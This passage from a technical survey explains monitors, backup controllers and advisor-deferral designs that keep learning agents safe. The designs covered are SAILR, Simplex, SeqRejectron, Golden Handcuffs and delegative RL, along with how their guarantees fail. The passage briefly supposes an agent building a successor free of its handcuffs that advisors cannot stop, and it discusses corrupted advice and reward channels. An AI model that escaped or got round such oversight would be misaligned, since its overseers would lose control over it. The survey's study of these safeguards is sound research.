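A monitor can also protect an agent during training. Human overseers can block dangerous actions, but software can do so at every step. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, introduced SAILR, an algorithm that compares the estimated risk of an action with that of the backup policy. Let D(s, a) be the estimated chance of ending in an unsafe state if the agent takes action a in state s and the backup acts from then on. SAILR overrides the action if

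D(s, a) − D(s, backup) > η

where η is a small threshold. For example, with η = 2%, SAILR blocks an action with a risk of 4% if the backup's risk is 1%. If the backup's own risk is 60%, it allows an action with a risk of 61%. A fixed limit of 2% would block every action in that second state, although handing over to the backup would hardly help.

If the risk estimates are suitably pessimistic, the monitored agent's total risk is at most the backup's estimated risk from the starting state plus η/(1 − γ). The proof uses the performance difference lemma, with risk in place of reward. At γ = 0.99, a threshold η of 0.01% adds at most one percentage point, but a threshold of 1% adds up to 100 points, which makes the guarantee worthless. These risks are also discounted, so catastrophes late in a long run count for little.

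SAILR ends the agent's training episode at every override and gives the agent a reward of −1, so the agent learns to avoid overrides and can eventually run without the monitor. Wagener and colleagues prove that removing the monitor then adds at most ε to the agent's risk, where ε is the amount by which the agent's expected total reward falls short of the best possible in this modified task. A useful bound requires a nearly optimal agent, because total rewards at γ = 0.99 can be as high as 100. If the best possible total is 100, an agent that achieves 99% of it has ε = 1, and the bound guarantees nothing about its safety. The agent may also lose reward if the best policy would often have triggered overrides.

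Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR in simulation on a point robot that had to circle at high speed within a narrow area, and on the half-cheetah, a running robot that had to keep one body part within a range of heights. On the half-cheetah, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer safety violations in training than three standard methods, and it earned a reward after training comparable to one of theirs. One version of SAILR, whose monitor used a simple rule based on predicted height, had no violations in training but was consistently unsafe without the monitor. Wagener and colleagues think this rule blocked every action in some states, so the agent had no safe action to learn there.

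Phan and colleagues had already found that a backup controller can keep an agent from learning which actions are dangerous. They trained agents to balance a pendulum while a backup replaced every unrecoverable action. An agent that learned from the replacement actions later attempted an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, but one that instead received a large penalty for proposing such actions did so in none of them.

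While the backup was in control, they also retrained the rover's neural controller on simulated results of what it would have done. After about 71,000 updates, the controller would have needed the backup in 0.8% of test runs, down from 10%, and it reached the target in 97%, up from 86.5%.

### Learned monitors and newer backups

Computing reachable states is slow and often overcautious, so Miller and colleagues trained a neural network to choose between the controllers. The network received a reward for each step that used the untrusted controller and a penalty for any safety violation. They prove that if the penalty is at least r/(γⁿ(1 − γ)), where r is the largest reward for one step and n is the number of states, the best policy is safe whenever a safe one exists. In the experiments they replaced n with the episode length, so with γ = 0.995 and episodes of 400 steps, the penalty is nearly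 1,500 times r.

They compared the network with a monitor that computed reachable states in simulated driving and flying tasks:

| Task | Untrusted controller's share of the time, learned monitor | Same, reachability monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 54% | 12% |
| Aircraft among buildings | 89% | 65% |
| Vehicle with an obstacle | 53% | 78% |

In the aircraft task, the network took about 3.8 milliseconds per decision, compared with 193 for the other monitor. Neither monitor allowed a violation in 100 further runs of each task with random settings. But the proof covers only the best policy, which training may not find. The evidence that the learned monitor is safe therefore comes from these tests, and 100 runs without a failure only show that the failure rate is probably below 3%.

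More recent work keeps a verified component and tries to make it less restrictive. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, give a mobile robot several backups and switch between them, which widens the range of states in which the untrusted controller may act. Their system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults and when the untrusted controller was a network trained to copy examples. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) keeps a learned component, the neural certificate, but verifies it while the system runs. A neural certificate is a network whose output is supposed to prove that a system is safe.

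### How the guarantee can fail

The monitor's model of the machine and its surroundings must be correct. If the road in the car example is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s² instead of 5, a monitor that switches at the last permissible moment lets the car hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s. Desai and colleagues assumed that all obstacles were stationary and known in advance, and that there was no wind. Damage can also make a model wrong after years of correct operation. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) therefore added a second trigger, which monitors uncertainty and can switch to a fault-tolerant backup.

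The monitor also needs accurate information about the system's state. Sha and colleagues stated this as an assumption in 1995, and it is still difficult to meet. Phan and colleagues' rover has 32 distance sensors, and its safety calculation assumes that an obstacle extends at most 1 cm towards the rover in the gap between two sensors. This assumption is reasonable for the test obstacles, which were at least 50 cm across, but a chair leg could fit in the gap.

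Finally, the monitor and the backup must work when needed. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the untrusted controller, so if an operating-system fault crashes the backup or the monitor, the safety guarantee no longer holds. In Desai and colleagues' 104 hours of simulated flight, backups prevented 109 potential failures, but there were 34 crashes. In all of them, the monitor had switched to the backup, but the computer did not run it in time. They expect that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent such crashes. Sha suggests building the backup into a programmable chip, where operating-system faults cannot affect it.

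A second copy of the same backup protects against a broken chip but not against a design error, because both copies fail in the same situation. *GURU* describes such shared software faults as the main common-cause concern in digital control systems for nuclear plants, and using different designs as the established defence.

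## Returning control when the situation is unfamiliar

The monitors in aircraft and robots work because engineers can calculate which states are dangerous. When they cannot, an agent may still be able to detect that its experience does not cover the current situation and hand control to an advisor (a human or policy that its designers trust). Because this trigger depends on unfamiliarity rather than danger, designers do not need to list possible disasters, but they do need to define "unfamiliar" precisely.

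### Stopping when rival policies disagree

Goel and colleagues use disagreement to define when a situation is unfamiliar and their policy should hand control to an expert. Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, learns to imitate the expert in one environment and then must act in another, where the same actions may have different effects. It is given m recorded episodes from the training environment, which include the expert's actions, and n from the new environment, which show only the states the expert visited. A carmaker might similarly have complete records from its own fleet in one city but only dashcam footage from another, which shows the road but not the steering.

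The agent should rarely stop in the training environment. In the new environment, its expected cost before stopping should be at most slightly higher than the expert's under the same stopping rule. Both requirements are needed because an agent could meet the first by never stopping or the second by stopping immediately.

In the simplest version, the expert is deterministic and belongs to a known, finite class of policies, Π. The algorithm has four steps:

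1. Keep every policy in Π that matches all of the expert's recorded actions.
2. Pick any one of these as the learned policy.
3. Use the recordings from the new environment to choose a small set of the others as validators.
4. Follow the learned policy until a validator would act differently, then stop.

The expert's own policy always survives step 1. Until the learned policy departs from it, the expert could have produced the same run, so the only danger is that the learned policy departs before any validator disagrees. Using every surviving policy as a validator would remove this danger, but the agent might then stop all the time, even in the training environment, because a large class is likely to contain some policy that disagrees.

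A few validators are enough to make failure unlikely. Suppose an opponent draws a rival policy from a distribution p, and the designer draws K validators from the same distribution. In any recorded episode, each of these K + 1 policies either first disagrees with the learned policy at some step or never does. The validators fail only if the opponent's policy disagrees strictly before all of them. Because all K + 1 policies come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the earliest, so the validators fail with probability at most 1/(K + 1). With 19 validators, this bound is 5%, regardless of the episode's length or the number of policies in Π.

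The designer does not know p, but the minimax theorem for two-player games still applies. If the designer can limit the failure rate to 1/(K + 1) against every p known in advance, then some probability distribution for choosing K validators achieves the same limit against every rival, including the expert. About 1/ρ validators are therefore enough for an error level ρ. Goel and colleagues find such a distribution by simulating the game over many rounds.

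This error level is an average over random sets of validators, and a single set could have a much higher error. SeqRejectron therefore draws several sets and uses all the validators in them. Seven sets are enough for a guarantee that holds with 95% probability.

With equal numbers of both kinds of recording, the bounds on the stopping rate and the regret both shrink roughly as √(log|Π|/n). For a class of a million policies and a 95% guarantee, the formulas give:

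| Recorded episodes of each kind | Stops in the training environment, at most | Regret in the new environment, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 18% | 71% of the highest possible cost |
| 100,000 | 5.3% | 22% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.6% | 6.8% |

These are worst-case figures, and real performance may be much better. They depend on the episode length H only through the highest possible cost and the size of Π. Goel and colleagues also analysed a simpler method that treats each step as a separate problem and needs about H² times as many recordings.

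Experts who act partly at random need a different test, since two policies may differ slightly at every step without ever clearly disagreeing. The agent adds up the squared Hellinger distance between the policies at each step and stops when the total for some validator exceeds a threshold θ. If the learned policy brakes with probability 0.5 and a validator with probability 0.6, each step adds about 0.005, so a threshold of 0.1 allows 19 such steps. Randomness also makes learning slower. Halving the error bound takes four times as many labelled recordings for a deterministic expert but up to 32 times as many for a random one. Goel and colleagues prove that every algorithm of this type needs at least about an eightfold increase for a random expert, even if each episode has only one step.

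Similar bounds apply to the costs after a handover, so the guarantee also limits how often the agent can leave the expert in an unrecoverable situation.

One experiment used a simulated lunar lander that learned without wind and then had to land in wind after a stronger initial push. In each of 20 trials, the agent had 30 recordings from each environment. As θ rose, handovers quickly fell to almost none without wind but declined much more gradually in wind. At θ = 2, the agent reliably detected the change. However, the experiment used three validators picked by a heuristic, because nobody has found an efficient way to run the exact method for random policies.

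The method's weakest point is that it needs recordings of the expert in the new environment. A carmaker can collect these for a particular city, but not for an unforeseen flood. The main guarantee also doesn't limit how often the agent stops in the new environment, so an agent facing a large change may hand over control almost immediately. Finally, the method requires the expert to belong to Π. If the best policy in Π departs from the expert in 1% of episodes, a modified algorithm still works, but its error bound includes a term proportional to the square root of 1%, which is 10%.

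### Asking for help when no similar case is known

An agent that can consult an advisor while it runs does not need recordings in advance. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* studies an agent that receives an input in each of T rounds and either acts on its own or asks for help. If it asks, the advisor shows what they would do, and the agent does the same.

The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The probability of surviving the whole run is therefore the product of the payoffs, but most learning theory maximises their sum. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 in every round has a sum close to the maximum, even though its risk of catastrophe accumulates over the rounds, as with the unreliable green light.

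Regret is the logarithm of the advisor's survival probability minus the logarithm of the agent's. As the planned length of the run increases, both the total regret and the proportion of rounds in which the agent asks the advisor must approach 0. The usual goal, that the average regret per round approaches 0, is too weak for this problem.

The agent never observes its payoffs, since in practice people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the advisor's answers, so it needs a way to apply them to new inputs. The paper assumes "local generalization", which means that if the advisor would take some action for input x′, taking that action for input x lowers the payoff by at most L times the distance between x and x′, compared with following the advisor at x. For example, a doctor's advice to ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably also holds for a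 similar 3.1 mm spot.

#### Why similarity is not enough

This assumption alone does not make the problem solvable. Suppose each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and we divide that interval into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing the safe action in one section gives no information about the others. If the agent asks about far fewer inputs than there are sections, it has to guess most of the time and is wrong in about half of all rounds.

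With f sections and L = 1, a wrong action can have an average risk of 1/(4f). Increasing f makes each mistake less dangerous but leaves more sections without an answer. With 10,000 rounds and 100 questions, a bad case for the agent has 1,000 sections. The agent then makes about 5,000 mistakes at an average risk of 1 in 4,000, so its probability of surviving is roughly 29%. With 100 million rounds and 10,000 questions, a bad case has a million sections, and the probability falls to about 4 in a million.

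Although the advisor in this example never causes a catastrophe, any agent that asks it questions at a rate approaching 0 is almost certain to cause one eventually in the worst case. An agent that asks so rarely can therefore be safe only if the advisor's behaviour follows a pattern that the agent can learn.

#### When both regret and questions become negligible

The positive result assumes that the advisor's policy belongs to a known class that satisfies one of two conditions:

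- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs to which its policies can assign two actions in every possible combination. The inputs must then also be "smooth", meaning that no small set of them is much more likely than its size would suggest.

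Smoothness matters even for policies with a single cut-off, such as "operate if the reading is above c", a class with VC dimension 1. An adversary can force a mistake every time by repeatedly choosing readings between the highest known "no" and the lowest known "yes". Smooth inputs rarely fall into that gap as it shrinks.

The algorithm combines ordinary learning with a test of familiarity. For learning, it uses a standard method called Hedge, which gives every candidate policy a weight and reduces the weights of those that contradict the advisor. The agent occasionally asks the advisor questions at random to get the data for this. It then picks a policy at random according to the weights. Before acting on that policy, the agent looks for the closest earlier input for which the advisor took the action it now proposes. If that input is too far from the current one, the agent asks the advisor.

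Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the distance test limits how much risk each one adds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent with one-dimensional inputs makes about 100 mistakes in a million rounds. The distance limit is 0.0001, so each mistake adds a risk of at most 0.0001 · L, and the total is at most about 0.01 · L. For a longer run, the designer sets a smaller distance limit, which reduces the risk of each mistake faster than the number of mistakes grows.

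For n-dimensional inputs, the total regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), again ignoring constants and logarithms. In one dimension, the agent would ask in about 10% of a million rounds, but in ten dimensions it would take 10⁴² rounds to reach that proportion.

#### Irreversible moves and reward

An agent with a task must do more than avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues extend the method to MDPs with irreversible moves and possibly infinitely many states, where the agent gets a single attempt without resets. They define regret by running the agent and the advisor separately from the same starting state and comparing their total rewards. Earlier regret bounds for agents with outside help in such environments, including Kosoy's for delegative reinforcement learning, covered only finitely many states.

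The extension still has the agent ask in unfamiliar states, because an agent that is reliably safe in this model also earns nearly as much as the advisor. The agent never observes payoffs, so its behaviour does not depend on them, and the safety guarantee must hold for every payoff function that satisfies the similarity assumption. One can therefore choose a payoff that measures how likely an action is to keep the agent among the states the advisor would reach. If the total regret for every such payoff is at most R, the agent's states at any step are nearly as good as the advisor's.

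Plaut and colleagues split the reward regret into two parts. The agent loses at most R per step by being in worse states than the advisor, or TR over T steps. If rewards also satisfy the similarity assumption, it loses at most another R over the whole run by choosing worse actions in those states. The reward regret is therefore at most (T + 1)R. With R = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, the agent loses at most about 100 units of reward, or about 0.01 per step.

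In n dimensions, the average reward lost per step and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks a question both shrink roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this is 3% after a million steps in one dimension, 10% in two and 53% in ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear when n is large. They suggest giving the agent recordings at the start so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with questions.

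The most doubtful assumption is that the agent can measure familiarity accurately. If the risk jumps when a spot exceeds 3 mm, then spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm must be far apart in the agent's measure of distance, although they look almost identical. The agent does not need to know L or construct the measure itself, but it must be given the correct distances. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unusual inputs, which does not exist.

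### The Golden Handcuffs agent

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) design an agent with one or more trusted advisors. Like AIXI, it is an idealised Bayesian agent whose prior favours simpler environments. It needs neither a class of candidate policies nor a measure of distance.

Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. The agent cannot rule out such a reward in situations unlike any it has experienced. Once it has come to expect good rewards, it could therefore lose far more than it could gain by trying something new.

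If the agent assigns probability q to receiving −L at every step from now on, its predicted value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. With L = 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough to bring the value down to −1, the level at which an advisor takes over.

#### The control loop

Unless an advisor period is already in progress, the agent goes through the following procedure at each step t:

1. Compute V, the highest value that any policy attains under the agent's beliefs. If V ≤ −1, let an advisor act for one step.
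2. Whatever V is, start a longer advisor period with probability t^(−1/3). Choose an advisor at random and leave it in control for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps.
3. If neither rule applies, take the action with the highest predicted value.

Without the random periods of advisor control, the agent might never discover that an advisor knows a better strategy, because a Bayes-optimal agent can stop exploring too soon. These periods become rarer but longer as the run continues, and their share of the time approaches 0 very slowly. With γ = 0.99, a period that starts around step one million lasts about 230 steps, and the average gap between periods is about 100 steps, so the advisors are in control about 70% of the time. That share falls to 26% around step one billion and 4% around step one trillion.

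Over an infinite run, the expected number of takeovers at V ≤ −1 is at most L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w), where w is the prior probability of the true environment. For L = 999, γ = 0.99 and an environment with a 100-bit description, this bound is about 7 million steps.

#### How much reward it earns

Ebtekar and Cohen describe the agent's regret as order T^(2/3+ε). More exactly, they count the steps, among the first T, at which the agent's value is at least ε below the best advisor's. For any ε > 0, the expected count grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). The comparison includes only advisors with a sufficient chance of selection.

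The comparison starts from the agent's own history at each step, as in Leike and colleagues' work on Thompson sampling. This standard is lenient because it doesn't penalize the agent for having already fallen into a trap, so the guarantee that the agent avoids traps has to come from the separate safety result.

The constants are also very large. The theorem limits the sum of the squared shortfalls over T steps. Each squared shortfall is at most 1, so the sum cannot exceed T, and the limit is informative only when it is below T. With one advisor and the figures above, this first happens at about 2 × 10²⁵ steps. The agent may learn much faster, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

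#### Why it does not cause simple new events

The safety result covers any event E that a program can recognise from the history and the action just chosen. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest such program. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that there is a constant C for which the following holds:

If L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C), the optimising policy never causes E before an advisor has done so.

If E is a catastrophe that the advisors never cause, it never happens. Nobody has to tell the agent what E is or that it is bad. The advisors do not have to recognise dangerous actions either, as long as they know how to act safely themselves.

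The proof uses a hypothesis under which the world behaves exactly as observed until E happens, after which every reward is −L. No observation made before E can count against this hypothesis, so until then the agent gives it a probability of at least about 2^(−K(E)). If L is large enough, any action that causes E has a predicted value of −1 or lower. The optimising policy acts only when the best action has a value above −1, so it never takes such an action.

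Cohen, Bengio and colleagues used similar hypotheses to show how an agent could exploit an imitation of a human, but in Golden Handcuffs the same uncertainty discourages the agent from causing the event.

The protection weakens if advisors cause the event repeatedly. The optimising policy can cause the n-th occurrence of E only if n · log₂²(n + 1) exceeds L · 2^(−K(E)−C). If L · 2^(−K(E)−C) is 1,000, the optimising policy cannot cause any of the first 36 occurrences. Weakening the protection is sensible for harmless events, since the agent can gradually take over routine work that the advisors have shown to be acceptable.

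#### The price of a large L

Each additional bit in the description of E doubles the required L. A 100-bit program takes up about as much memory as a 12-letter word, yet protecting against an event of that complexity requires an L above 10³⁰, even if C is 0. At that L, the limit on the squared shortfalls is vacuous until about 10¹⁸⁸ steps. Many catastrophes that people care about would take far more than 100 bits to describe, but preventing some simpler event that has to come first may be enough.

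A large L also blocks useful new behavior, because the agent cannot tell whether something new is helpful or harmful. Ebtekar and Cohen note that the agent may be unable to achieve what none of its advisors can. More capable advisors would help, but designers would first have to establish that those advisors are safe.

The agent also cannot be computed exactly, and there are no experiments yet. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate it, since some recent work suggests that these networks share its bias toward simple explanations. Another problem is that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which an advisor may be unable to stop.

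### The earlier pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had already proved a similar safety result for a more complex agent. This agent plans for the worst case instead of extending the range of rewards. It takes its models of the world in order of probability until their combined probability exceeds β, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models.

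Suppose β is 95% and the three most probable models have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 8%. A bold policy has values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in these models, and a cautious one has values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The bold policy is much better on average, but the agent chooses the cautious one because its worst case is 0.4 rather than 0.1. If β were 85%, the agent would ignore the third model, because the first two have a total probability of 90%, and it would choose the bold policy.

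Pessimism discourages exploration, so this agent also needs an advisor. To decide whether to defer, it draws one model of the world and one of the advisor at random from its beliefs. It calculates how well that advisor would do in that world, and defers if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. It also defers whenever its worst-case value is 0.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the advisor's and that the probability of deferring approaches 0. They also show that the agent does not end up just copying the advisor. In one example, the advisor tosses a fair coin at each step, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 1/2. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, whatever β is.

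For a new event E, the relevant hypothesis is that every reward after E is 0. If the agent's worst-case set includes this hypothesis, causing E has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either prefers another action or defers. The probability that it never causes E before the advisor does is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the prior probability of the true environment and c, which depends on E, is the prior probability of the hypothesis relative to w. If w is 2^(−100) and c is 2^(−20), a 99% guarantee requires β to be within about 10⁻³⁸ of 1. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the advisor's control can raise the probability of the true environment considerably before the agent starts to act.

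Golden Handcuffs improves on this by replacing the worst-case calculation with an ordinary expected value and the sampling procedure with a fixed threshold. It can also learn from several advisors, its theorem gives a rate of learning, and the L it needs does not depend on how complex the true environment is. The older design's one advantage is that it can limit itself to events that programs recognise within a set amount of time and memory. A computer could then run an approximation in principle, but Ebtekar and Cohen expect it to be very slow.

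### Revocable control and one-time release

All these designs would do well in HeavenHell if the agent left the first action to the advisor. Whatever the trigger, this helps only if the advisor knows which action leads to Heaven and is available before the agent has to act.

An agent that permanently switches from a safe baseline policy to its preferred policy needs evidence covering every situation it will encounter later. If it can return control to the baseline, it needs evidence only for its current situation, provided it recognises an unfamiliar situation before taking an irreversible step.

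SeqRejectron hands control from the learned policy to the expert at most once per episode. An unnecessary handover affects only the rest of that episode, because the next one starts with the learned policy again. But the guarantee is an average for a single episode, so the risk that the validators disagree too late accumulates over many episodes.

The agent of Plaut and colleagues instead starts out dependent on the advisor everywhere. Each answer it receives in an unfamiliar state lets it take one action without asking from then on in a small region around that state, much as SPIBB releases one state-action pair at a time. The agent still asks questions at random, but otherwise it relies on the advisor's answer staying good in that region for the rest of the run.

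Golden Handcuffs comes closest to a switching policy with a safe baseline, because its advisors have complete control at the start. Their initial control follows from Ebtekar and Cohen's safety result if E is the trivial event that a step takes place. The n-th occurrence of E is then step n, so the optimising policy cannot act until n · log₂²(n + 1) exceeds L divided by a constant. If that quotient is a million, the advisors control roughly the first 6,300 steps. After that, the agent can act for itself, but it returns control to the advisors whenever its predicted value falls to −1 again. It may even do this when nothing unusual is happening in the world, at a step whose number has a very short description, such as a large power of two.

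## Delegating to an advisor who avoids disasters

An agent with a trustworthy advisor can judge whether an action is safe by asking whether the advisor would ever take it. Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning is based on this test. At each step, the agent either acts by itself or delegates. When it delegates, the advisor chooses the action, and the agent observes the choice and the resulting state. The environment may contain traps, and the agent gets a single attempt. It learns which actions are safe by watching the advisor, and it can eventually earn much more reward than the advisor does.

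### What makes an advisor sane

Kosoy calls an advisor ε-sane if it meets two conditions in every state:

- It never takes an action that loses long-term value, so it never enters a trap.
- With probability greater than ε, it takes an action that is optimal for all γ close enough to 1.

A sane advisor may still perform badly forever. No choice among slot machines is a trap, so an advisor who picks machines at random is sane if ε is small enough. An agent that always delegates to this advisor is safe, but its regret never shrinks.

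In an earlier version, Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), only the advisor sees the rewards, so the agent has to infer its goal from the advisor's choices. The better an action is, the more often the advisor has to choose it. A reader asked whether an advisor who chooses partly at random would sometimes fall into a trap. Kosoy replied that it might, but that the theorem requires the advisor to be more careful when more of the future is at stake, so the probability of falling into a trap goes to 0 as the horizon t grows. The agent delegates on the order of t^(2/3) times, or roughly 10,000 times in a million steps.

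In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), the agent can see the rewards, so the advisor needs to choose well only occasionally, but it must never enter a trap.

### How the agent decides

The agent starts with N equally probable hypotheses. Each describes both the environment and the advisor's policy, and under each of them the advisor is sane. The agent divides time into periods of T steps and proceeds as follows:

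1. At the start of a period, draw one hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities.
2. At each step, find the action that is optimal under this hypothesis.
3. Take that action if, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor would sometimes take it in the current state. Otherwise, delegate.
4. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a delegation, the advisor's choice.
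5. Discard every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it drew, then for the rest of the period it takes any action that passes the test in step 3, and delegates to the advisor when no action passes.

The agent uses Thompson sampling with a safety test. It discards improbable hypotheses so that it can take calculated risks. Otherwise, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could stop the agent from ever taking a useful action on its own.

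The agent can take an action without asking even if it has never seen the advisor take that action in that state. Suppose the advisor brakes at a few red lights, and under every hypothesis that fits those observations, the advisor brakes at all red lights. The agent may then brake at any red light without asking. The guarantees therefore depend on the number of hypotheses, not the number of states.

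A toy problem from the discussion of *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows how this works. One of three actions is a trap, one earns 0 and one earns 1. The agent does not know which is which, so it has six hypotheses. Suppose the advisor picks between the two harmless actions by coin toss. Any action the agent proposes first is the trap under two of the six hypotheses, so the agent delegates. If the advisor's action earns 1, the agent can repeat it forever. If it earns 0, two hypotheses remain, and each of the other actions is the trap under one of them, so the agent delegates again.

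On average, the agent delegates twice and then earns a reward of 1 at every step, while the advisor alone would keep averaging 0.5. If the advisor chose the best action only 5% of the time, the agent would delegate 20 times on average.

### The number of delegations and the regret

The agent delegates a limited number of times because each delegation is informative. When it delegates in step 3, the hypothesis it drew has probability at least η, and under that hypothesis the advisor takes the proposed action with probability above ε. Under another hypothesis, which also has probability at least η, the advisor never takes that action. Whatever the advisor does therefore shifts the probabilities of the hypotheses, and Kosoy proves that each delegation gives the agent information of order ηε on average. Since the agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, the expected number of delegations is at most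 of order ln N / (ηε).

With 10 hypotheses, η = 1% and ε = 10%, the exact formula gives about 6,000 delegations, excluding runs in which the agent discards the true hypothesis. If each hypothesis is equally likely to be true, the probability of discarding the true one is at most (N − 1)η, or 9% here. As long as the agent keeps the true hypothesis, it takes only actions that the real advisor might take, so it cannot enter a trap. The probability that it ever enters one is therefore also at most 9%. Lowering η makes the agent safer but increases the number of delegations.

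The regret, averaged over the N hypotheses, is at most

C · [ηN + b/T + √((1 − γ)T · ln N / η) + ((1 − γ)T · ln N / η²) · (1/ε + A)]

Here C is an unspecified constant, A is the number of actions, and b is the loss from a recoverable mistake, measured in steps of reward. The term ηN covers the risk of discarding the true hypothesis, and b/T covers recoverable mistakes whose effects last beyond the period in which the agent made them. The square root covers the loss from periods spent acting on wrong hypotheses, and the last term covers the loss from delegating.

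Kosoy sets η proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T proportional to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). All four terms then shrink as (1 − γ)^(1/4), while the number of delegations grows only as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the horizon increases 10,000-fold, from 10,000 to 100 million steps, the regret bound falls to a tenth and the number of delegations rises only tenfold. Because η and T depend on γ, the designer has to choose the horizon in advance.

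The constants are large. For a guarantee that holds in each world separately, the factor in front of (1 − γ)^(1/4) includes N^(3/2). With 10 hypotheses, 3 actions, ε = 10% and b = 9, this guarantee is vacuous for horizons shorter than about 300 million steps, even if C is 1.

Michael Cohen objected in a comment on the 2017 version that the result seemed to apply only to ergodic MDPs, because a proof assumes that the agent can reach every state from the starting state. Kosoy did not answer, but the objection appears to be mistaken. The assumption only removes states that the agent could never visit. HeavenHell satisfies it but is not ergodic, because the agent can reach both Heaven and Hell from the start but cannot leave either.

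### Corrupted rewards and advice

The advisor may become unreliable during the run, for example because someone has manipulated it or interfered with the channel that carries its advice. Kosoy calls a state corrupt if either the advisor or the reward signal is no longer reliable in it. The regret bound still holds if the advisor, while uncorrupted, never takes an action that could lead to corruption, and if the agent loses little reward by avoiding corruption.

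With a small change to the algorithm, the agent replaces the corrupt states under each hypothesis with a single inescapable state where every reward is 0. The agent then treats corruption as another trap and avoids it, even if the corrupted signal would have shown very high rewards. *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Kosoy was a research associate, adds that the protection from traps covers harmful changes the agent might make to itself.

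### When the danger is already present

Kosoy acknowledged that the requirement was "still unrealistic for humans in the real world", because it assumes the advisor can already avoid every catastrophe. Suppose a dam has a small chance of bursting each day until somebody repairs it. Every day of delay loses some long-term value, so an advisor counts as sane only if they start the best possible repair at once. An agent that needs such an advisor cannot prevent a disaster that the advisor could not prevent alone.

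In November 2017, Kosoy therefore introduced a version with three kinds of states:

- In safe states, the catastrophe is no longer a threat, and the advisor must be sane in the original sense.
- In dangerous states, a catastrophe may strike at any step, and the advisor may make occasional serious mistakes.
- In corrupt states, the agent can no longer rely on its rewards or its advisor.

The agent has to get from the dangerous states to the safe ones without entering a corrupt state. Kosoy's bound uses three quantities:

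- α is 1 − γ, so the planning horizon is about 1/α steps.
- δ is the probability per step of a catastrophe in a dangerous state. It also limits how often the advisor makes a serious mistake there.
- τ̄ is the expected mitigation time, the average number of steps that the optimal policy takes to reach a safe state. Despite the similar symbol, it is unrelated to the trigger time τ.

The regret is of order

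max(δ/α, 1) · (τ̄α)^(1/4) + τ̄δ

The last term is roughly the risk that even the optimal policy faces before it reaches safety. The factor δ/α appears because an agent can have small regret and still take much longer to reach safety. Losing 1% of the value over a horizon of a million steps may mean staying in danger for 10,000 extra steps, each with a risk of δ.

In the most interesting cases, catastrophes come much sooner than the end of the horizon (δ is much larger than α), and mitigation takes only a small part of the horizon (τ̄α is much smaller than 1). The bound then simplifies to

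O(δ · τ̄^(1/4) · α^(−3/4))

#### Finding a code in time

Kosoy's example resembles disarming a bomb with a code of n binary digits. The agent can type a digit or delete the last one. Once it has entered n digits, typing another confirms the code, which ends the danger if the code is correct and causes a catastrophe if it is wrong. The catastrophe can also happen on its own with probability δ at each typing or deleting step. All rewards are 1 before a catastrophe and 0 afterwards.

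The advisor does not know the code but has some ability to recognise it. While the code on the display is incomplete, the advisor types 0, types 1 or deletes a digit with equal probability. When the display shows a full code, the advisor confirms it with probability ε if it is correct and only δ if it is wrong, and otherwise deletes a digit.

The mitigation time τ̄ is n, since the optimal policy simply types the code. Kosoy lets δ shrink as n^(−5) and α as n^(−6). The agent's regret is then of order

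n^(−5) · n^(1/4) · n^(18/4) = n^(−1/4)

The agent's probability of catastrophe is also O(n^(−1/4)), which goes to 0 as n grows. The optimal policy has a lower probability, of order n^(−4). The advisor alone wanders among 2ⁿ codes with a risk of n^(−5) per step, so its probability of catastrophe approaches 1.

When n = 30, there are about a billion codes, and the catastrophe occurs once in 24 million steps on average. The advisor has less than a 1% chance of even typing the correct code in time. The optimal policy takes 31 steps, with about a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe.

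The agent has an advantage largely because its N hypotheses leave only N candidate codes to consider, while the advisor types at random. Kosoy keeps N fixed as n grows. Suppose there are 10 candidates and ε is 10%. The agent can type a candidate and delegate, and if the advisor deletes a digit, the agent can retype it and delegate again. There is only a 1% chance that the advisor would reject the correct code 44 times in a row. Testing all 10 candidates this way takes at most about 1,500 steps, with a risk below 0.01%.

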